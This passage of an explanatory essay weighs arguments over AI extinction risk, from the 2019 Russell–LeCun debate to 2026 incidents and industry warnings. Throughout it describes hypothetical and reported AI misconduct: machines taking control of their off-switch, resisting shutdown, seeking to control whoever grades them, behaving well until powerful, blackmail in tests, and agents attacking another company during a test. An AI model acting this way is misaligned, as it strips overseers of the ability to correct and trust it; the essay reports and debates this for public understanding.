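2. Only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
3. Competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved in some unforeseen way.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
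5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

The first reason holds for a single delivery but not for a robot that runs a café. The third holds as long as the machine lets people change its objective, and Bostrom had argued that a capable machine might not. LeCun answered that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly but can influence a person only through education and laws. The fifth reason has become less convincing because general-purpose language models now outperform many programs built for one task, such as translation.

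Zador argued that killing everyone would almost never be the robot's best way to stay on. If people could still hurt the robot, he said, killing them would be very risky, because others might retaliate or send robots built to protect humans. If the robot were all-powerful, it would have endless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a machine nobody could ever switch off.

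This is a good argument against assuming that a machine would choose extinction. But in the force field example, the robot still has a reason to take control of its off-switch, which is the point Russell was defending. People would survive but could no longer correct the robot if its goal turned out to be slightly wrong.

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he accepted was true, but he asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that anyone who built a coffee robot capable of killing would teach it that coffee isn't worth a life, though she accepted that aligning machines with human values was still a research problem. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, answered that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release AI before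 it is safe enough.

### Where the debate stalled

The two sides then argued about Facebook. LeCun said that designers can correct objectives quickly, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the designers had given the platform the wrong objective. He said the platform was not very intelligent but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun called the episode unremarkable because, he said, the company had noticed the bad effects and fixed them.

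Each of them was partly right. Competent people do give powerful systems bad objectives, so LeCun's safeguards are harder to build than he suggested. Facebook could change its software's objective because the software had no way to stop anyone from doing so, but the disagreement is about a machine that could prevent such a change.

LeCun also claimed that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed on purpose. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit and, according to Russell, outwitted everyone who tried to restrain them. The example shows that pursuing a fixed objective can do enormous damage without malice. It is a weaker model of a sudden takeover, because the damage took decades and people ran the companies throughout.

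Near the end, LeCun said he thought the two sides agreed that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to mediate. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. A 0.1% chance of losing all 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 8.3 million lives, so Russell's caution would be reasonable even at those odds. But nobody in the debate could show whether the chance of failure was 0.1% or 10%.

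Bengio also gave a reason to doubt that people can always fix problems as they appear. When only individual humans had power, mistakes in laws and incentives did limited, local damage. More powerful agents are better at exploiting such mistakes and do more damage when they succeed, which leaves less time to respond. LeCun's experience with earlier technologies therefore becomes a weaker guide as machines grow more powerful.

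LeCun also thought the argument was premature because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks with no way of departing from them. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". This was a fair description of AI at the time, but companies now sell agents that plan their own work on the open internet, so it is no longer a reason to postpone the argument.

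### What the worried researchers rely on now

In 2019, Bengio thought that machines able to defeat human safeguards were probably not close, and that it seemed reasonable to expect a solution. He has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI. According to an article quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. His reasoning is close to Omohundro's argument, which also starts from a system that has goals.

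A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would earn the most money, take that action, and ask again. Bengio's proposal would also need a way to stop people from doing this, even though most AI companies are trying to build agents.

Hinton relies on instrumental convergence more openly than anyone else in this group. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI agents would quickly develop the sub-goals of staying alive and gaining more control. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which allowed for exceptions. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

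Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a 2025 essay on why alignment remains unsolved, he uses instrumental convergence to explain why he worries about training AI on long tasks that require it to influence the world. Resources and power help with such tasks, so training that rewards success could select for systems that try to accumulate them. A system trained this way wouldn't have to work out Bostrom's argument for itself, because the training may have made power-seeking a habit.

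In September 2026, Paul Christiano wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A loss of control could also begin if training taught a system to seek high scores instead of helping people. The Hugging Face attack may be an early example of this.

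Instrumental convergence applies at a later stage of this scenario. A system that pursues high scores has a reason to control whatever sets them, since people could otherwise mark it down or retrain it. But it needs little raw material, because a score is only a number. People would be in danger mainly because they could interfere with the grading, rather than because their atoms are useful. This fits Christiano's earlier view that several other causes are more likely to kill people than an AI's indifference to them.

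Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video that he saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (September 2026). Nanda was also one of the two DeepMind researchers who traced Gemini's resistance to shutdown mostly to confusing instructions. So a researcher can doubt one of the most famous pieces of evidence for self-preservation in current models and still consider the long-term danger very serious.

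### What the unconvinced say now

LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, said in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about recent incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents involved were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable.

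He is right that better security would have stopped the attack. The claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to defend. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and the investigators found that agents recognized the attack was outside their task.

LeCun's explanation also weakens his own earlier argument. In 2019 he said that nobody would be foolish enough to build powerful AI without proper safeguards, but he now says that many leading laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If they do, his confidence has to depend on people correcting their mistakes before a system is too powerful to correct, and the debate stalled on that point. LeCun could answer that people are correcting them, since the attack did no lasting harm to humanity and companies now have good reason to improve their sandboxes.

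Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions the second link. In a 2019 New York Times article, she discussed Russell's example of a machine that solves climate change by eliminating people, and found it implausible that a machine could be intelligent enough to do this without understanding that people would not want it. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's goals. If intelligence and values develop together, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips may be impossible to build.

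Today's models do understand what people want, which supports part of her objection to Russell's example. But the models that used blackmail in Anthropic's tests often understood that it was wrong. Her evidence comes from humans, whose values and intelligence evolved together, so it gives little reason to think that machines must develop the same way.

At a 2023 public debate in Toronto, Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Mitchell called extinction scenarios ungrounded speculation and noted that people had exaggerated the dangers of earlier technologies. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but a poor way to estimate this risk, because if an extinction warning had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

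### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply to the paperclip argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

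The obvious reply is that a clever system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect the things a rogue system might attack. These are real advantages, though examining a system's internal workings helps less if developers can't interpret what they find.

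Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean, unusually, that research might show the true risk is zero. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and astronomers took the risk seriously until further measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement now could show whether it will happen in the next ten years. The possibility that the true risk of misalignment is zero is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the risk small in the meantime.

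Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hubinger that the kind of training most likely to go wrong is reinforcement learning that optimizes one objective over a long period. Their example is a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles to score points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, while Hubinger fears that they will be effective. Agents have become much better at long tasks since their essay came out, partly through reinforcement learning, so Hubinger's view now looks stronger. But those agents start out as models trained on human writing, and they have far more information about what people want than the boat program did.

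In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a system.

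The last admission matters most for the paperclip robot. They argued that a bad system would fail its early tests and go no further. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their harm while taking such a test, so early testing protects people only if the test itself is secure.

Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the incidents as mainly a security failure. They think an extra dollar is better spent on controlling agents than on aligning them, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also note that the misbehavior became public while the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and still far from able to do serious harm. This supports their view that warnings will come early enough, though that depends on later systems being equally bad at hiding what they do.

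The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. The dispute over control matters most for instrumental convergence, because effective controls would stop a system from gathering resources even if its goals led it to try. If systems eventually outgrow their controls, what happens to people will depend on those systems' goals.

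### What a signature shows

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction. A biologist who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a paperclip maximizer will wipe out humanity.

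More than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies issued a longer statement in July 2026. They called for an international framework that could slow the development of frontier AI if risks outpaced human oversight, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. The statement focuses on the automation of AI research, which could make systems improve faster than people can understand or control them. This concerns how quickly an AI might become powerful, the fourth link in the argument, but doesn't explain why a powerful AI would harm anyone. A person can also want the option of slowing down without expecting to need it.

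The signers are not a random sample of the companies' employees. If the companies had 20,000 technical staff between them, 1,100 signatures would be at most 5.5% of them. The list would not show whether the others disagreed, never saw the statement or worried about their careers. Some people who think AI is too dangerous to build have also refused to work for these companies, so they could not have signed as employees. The statement is good evidence that more than a few eccentrics in the industry are concerned, but it can't show how common that concern is.

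### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in a series of posts on X. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that his post passed 150 million views within days.

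Coxon said Anthropic was racing because it considered itself the only responsible laboratory and wanted to get there first, according to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. Several people still at the companies supported him. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

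Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies commonly think, but distinguished this from whether they are right. Marcus thinks viewers needn't worry about humanity ending within five years.

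Coxon's testimony is less informative about the mechanism. He told CNN that he was most afraid of AI making itself more intelligent, and acknowledged on X that he needed to get better at explaining how extinction would happen. He found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. That is understandable, since people could not predict AlphaGo's moves either, but he could still have explained why an AI would work against people. Instrumental convergence is one possible explanation.

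His supporters did not all have the same danger in mind either. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity. Alex Turner, who proved the theorems on power-seeking and left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that Coxon was right about what many researchers believe. Turner criticized the strong form of the argument in January, but he evidently still takes the danger seriously.

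Marks's remark about seniority would count against the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it. At Anthropic, however, many senior employees joined early, when the company was small and attracted people who already worried about AI safety. This may explain both their seniority and their concern.

### Who gains from the warnings

Critics attribute AI companies' warnings about AI to self-interest. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who considers extinction scenarios science fiction, told the Associated Press that they help laboratories recruit a certain type of person. Benthall (2026) notes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were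 preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

These critics have identified a real incentive, but it doesn't explain Coxon very well. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, and he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Drake Thomas, a former colleague, wrote that he would burn his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. That is weaker evidence, since he gave up nothing by writing it.

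The incentive also can't explain the argument's origin. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about machines that would use up the Earth long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and Benthall acknowledges that such concerns influenced many of the companies' founders. LeCun agrees with the critics that extinction is not a serious worry, but he disagrees that the warnings sell anything, calling them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

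Anthropic also plans to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Reuters story. This proves little either way, since companies that sell shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly because investors could sue them for leaving one out.

A better test of sincerity is whether a company asks for rules that match its warnings. The Transformer article *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that Anthropic's chief executive fails this test because he warns of civilizational catastrophe but proposes starting with transparency laws. Amodei may not fully believe his warnings, or he may be asking for what he thinks lawmakers will pass. In September 2026, he went further and called on the industry to slow down, though Anthropic released a new model the same month.

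People who dismiss the danger can have commercial motives too. Meta has created four political action committees to fight state-level AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. LeCun worked at Meta for years, and his new company, AMI Labs, may compete for money and staff with Anthropic, whose chief executive he calls deluded. But he rejected Russell's argument in 2019, long before he founded the company. Safety researchers also have a stake, since their funding depends on other people believing the danger is real.

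Money doesn't explain the disagreement, because people with little to gain also disagree with one another. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, while Mitchell, who works at a nonprofit institute, thinks those dangers are exaggerated.
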